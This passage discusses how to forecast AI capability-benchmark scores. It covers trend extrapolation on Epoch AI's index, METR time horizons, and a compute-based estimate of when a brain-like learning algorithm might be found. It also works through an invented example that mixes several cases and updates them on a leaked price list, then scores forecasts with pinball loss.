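Extending past trends has sometimes worked very well. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points per year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On 18 November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 153.1. A straight line from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, through Gemini 3 Pro rises by 13.9 points per year and, if extended, reaches 162.4 on 21 July 2026. The highest score by that date was 162.5.

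The same line reaches only 166.7 by 11 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe that score in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A trend fitted in September 2024 would also have been slightly too low, because reasoning models were just arriving.

A forecaster also has to choose which period's trend to extend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, compares the long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, with the trend for 2024 and 2025, when they doubled about every three and a half. It forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing. The choice between the two trends therefore depended partly on that share, which outsiders can't see.

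Erdil's more basic objection is that there is no trend to extend for a skill that models don't yet have. He points to a table of AI's abilities that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016. It doesn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. Anyone extending that year's trends would have expected the abilities in the table to improve and missed most of what people now use AI for.

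For skills that AI systems lack, Erdil prefers to estimate what a task would take, using the human brain as proof that the task is possible. By his figures, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. Companies can already match that in training, but they lack a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's. He reasons that evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and that AI developers have used perhaps 10³⁰ at most. If the number needed is equally likely to lie at any power of ten between these figures, a thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 would cover three of the 15 powers, giving a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the result is too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

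This calculation depends heavily on how one spreads the probability between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, and it doesn't predict the score of a model due next spring. But Erdil's point about missing skills also applies to short forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which almost every model does badly. A forecast based on those estimates will tend to be too low when models are about to acquire the skill.

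### A worked forecast

This example and all its numbers are invented. A forecaster expects a company to release a new model in a few months and wants to predict how many points higher it will score than the company's current best on an index like Epoch AI's. The forecaster considers three cases and assumes the possible gains in each follow a bell curve.

| Case | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Probability |
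|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities stay the same | 4 | 2 | 60% |
| The company trains harder in the field the index tests | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| The model belongs to a larger class | 10 | 3 | 15% |

At 14 points per year, a gain of 4 points is about three and a half months of ordinary progress. The probabilities are judgments, and a forecaster can start from how often the company has done each of these things before.

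The overall mean is the average of the three expected gains, weighted by their probabilities:

$$0.60\times 4 + 0.25\times 6 + 0.15\times 10 = 5.4$$

For the variance, the forecaster adds the square of each case's standard deviation to the square of its mean, averages the results in the same way, and subtracts the square of the overall mean:

$$0.60(2^2+4^2)+0.25(2^2+6^2)+0.15(3^2+10^2)-5.4^2 = 9.19$$

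The variance is 9.19, so the standard deviation is about 3.0. A forecaster who considered only the first case would have predicted 4 with a standard deviation of 2. Almost half of the variance, 4.44, comes from not knowing which case is true.

Then a price list leaks, showing that the new model will cost several times as much to use as the current one. The forecaster judges that such a list would be four times as likely to appear if the model belonged to a larger class as in either of the other cases. Multiplying the third probability by four gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.60, which add up to 1.45. Dividing each by 1.45 turns them back into probabilities of 41%, 17% and 41%. The new mean and variance are

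$$\frac{0.60\times 4+0.25\times 6+0.60\times 10}{1.45} = 6.8$$

$$\frac{0.60\times 20+0.25\times 40+0.60\times 109}{1.45}-6.83^2 = 13.7$$

The forecaster has learned something useful from the leak but is now less certain about the result. The standard deviation has risen from 3.0 to 3.7 because a larger class, which was unlikely before the leak, is now as likely as no change, and the two cases imply very different gains. Stronger evidence would narrow the forecast again. If the list were a hundred times as likely under a larger class as under no change, the larger class would have a probability of 95% and the standard deviation would be 3.2.

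The combined forecast is lopsided, so a mean and standard deviation don't describe it fully. Giving the probability of each range is clearer.

| Gain | First case only | All three cases | After the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| 3 to 6 | 53% | 44% | 33% |
| 6 to 10 | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| Above 10 | 0.1% | 8% | 21% |

Allowing for hidden changes matters most for the last row, because the forecaster who ignored them would have called a gain above 10 nearly impossible. Three cases may still be too few. A list made in early 2024 could easily have left out reasoning models, so it is sensible to reserve a few percent of the probability for something nobody has thought of.

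The index formula can convert these gains into scores on a single test. If the current model scores 50% on a test with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, gains of 4, 6 and 10 points correspond to scores of about 70%, 78% and 89%. The forecaster should widen the range further for a single test, because a company may have trained for that test more or less than for the other tests in the index.

### Which questions suffer least from hidden data?

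It is safer to forecast the best score from any company than the best score from one company, as Google's results show. Between 18 November 2025 and 21 July 2026, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by 9.4 points, almost exactly as the trend implied. Google held the lead at the start of that period, but its own best score rose by only about 1.6 points, so a forecaster who applied the trend to Google would have been almost 8 points too high in July. By 23 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which is where the earlier trend would have put it. The trend failed for Google in July largely because its next big release came later, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept the industry's highest score on trend.

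Broad indices are also safer to forecast than narrow tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who predicted both general scores perfectly and assumed the same ranking in software engineering would have picked the wrong leader.

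How much unknown training data affects forecasts of narrow test scores depends on why abilities usually rise together. Epoch AI's post on "Claudiness" describes two possibilities. One underlying ability may improve everything, in which case a company's hidden priorities matter little. Or companies may be working on many separate skills at once because customers want them all, in which case a skill will stall if a company stops training for it. According to the post, Claude's distinctive profile is slight evidence for the second possibility.

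Some narrow tests are more predictable than others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of open models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. The limit stayed stable on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro's exam questions, but kept rising on difficult mathematics. Pretrained models scored close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. Post-training, the stage outsiders know least about, therefore seems to matter more for those skills than for knowledge.

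| Question | How much hidden data matter |
|---|---|
| Best score from any company on a broad index | Least, because companies and skills partly balance out |
| Best score from any company on one narrow test | More, since one company's special effort can decide it |
| One company's score on a broad index | More, since its timing and model size matter |
| One company's score on one narrow test | Most |

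Revisions to a broad index can also make a forecast less accurate. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart give it 166. A 2-point change is half of a predicted 4-point gain. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes one revision, which changed how Epoch AI calculates the uncertainty of its scores. METR has also revised the test behind its time horizons. For seven models with results on both versions, Costa found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one.

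A good question specifies the agent software and the number of attempts, as well as the version of the test. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the organisers of the 2025 survey refused to count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts. The computer the agent uses can also affect its score. gu-log cites Anthropic research in which changing the size of the virtual machine moved SWE-bench scores by 6 points.

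### Scoring the forecast

A forecaster can state a forecast as percentiles, such as the values that the result has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. In the worked example, before the leak, these are 2.0, 5.0 and 9.4. With only the first case they are 1.4, 4.0 and 6.6. Zhang and colleagues scored their limits with the pinball loss, which suits forecasts of this kind. For a percentile $\tau$ (0.9 for the 90th), a forecast value $q$ and a result $y$, it is

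$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

A lower loss is better. A result 3 points above the 90th percentile gives a loss of 2.7, but one 3 points below it gives only 0.3, because results should usually fall below it. Forecasters minimize their expected loss by giving the percentiles they believe. Adding up the losses for the three percentiles gives these totals.

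| Actual gain | First case only | All three cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 6.92 | 3.84 |

If the company has made no hidden changes, a forecaster who ignored that possibility scores better than one who allowed for it. That advantage is small compared with what the same forecaster loses if the model turns out to be much stronger, but one release isn't enough to tell whose method is better. Over many forecasts, about 80% of results should fall between the forecast's 10th and 90th percentiles. Scoring a simple extension of the trend on the same questions would show whether adding cases for hidden changes improved the forecasts.

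Ten forecasts about one new model provide much less evidence than ten forecasts about different models, because a single hidden change in that model could make them all wrong in the same direction. Results from one tester can also share errors. METR's time-horizon tests produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection of public evidence on AI progress.

The probabilities of the cases themselves are harder to score, because the company may never say which case was true. Outsiders still disagree about why Mythos Preview was so strong. The score used to check the forecast is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2, the same as in the example's first case, so a forecast that misses by a point or two may have been right about the model's true ability.
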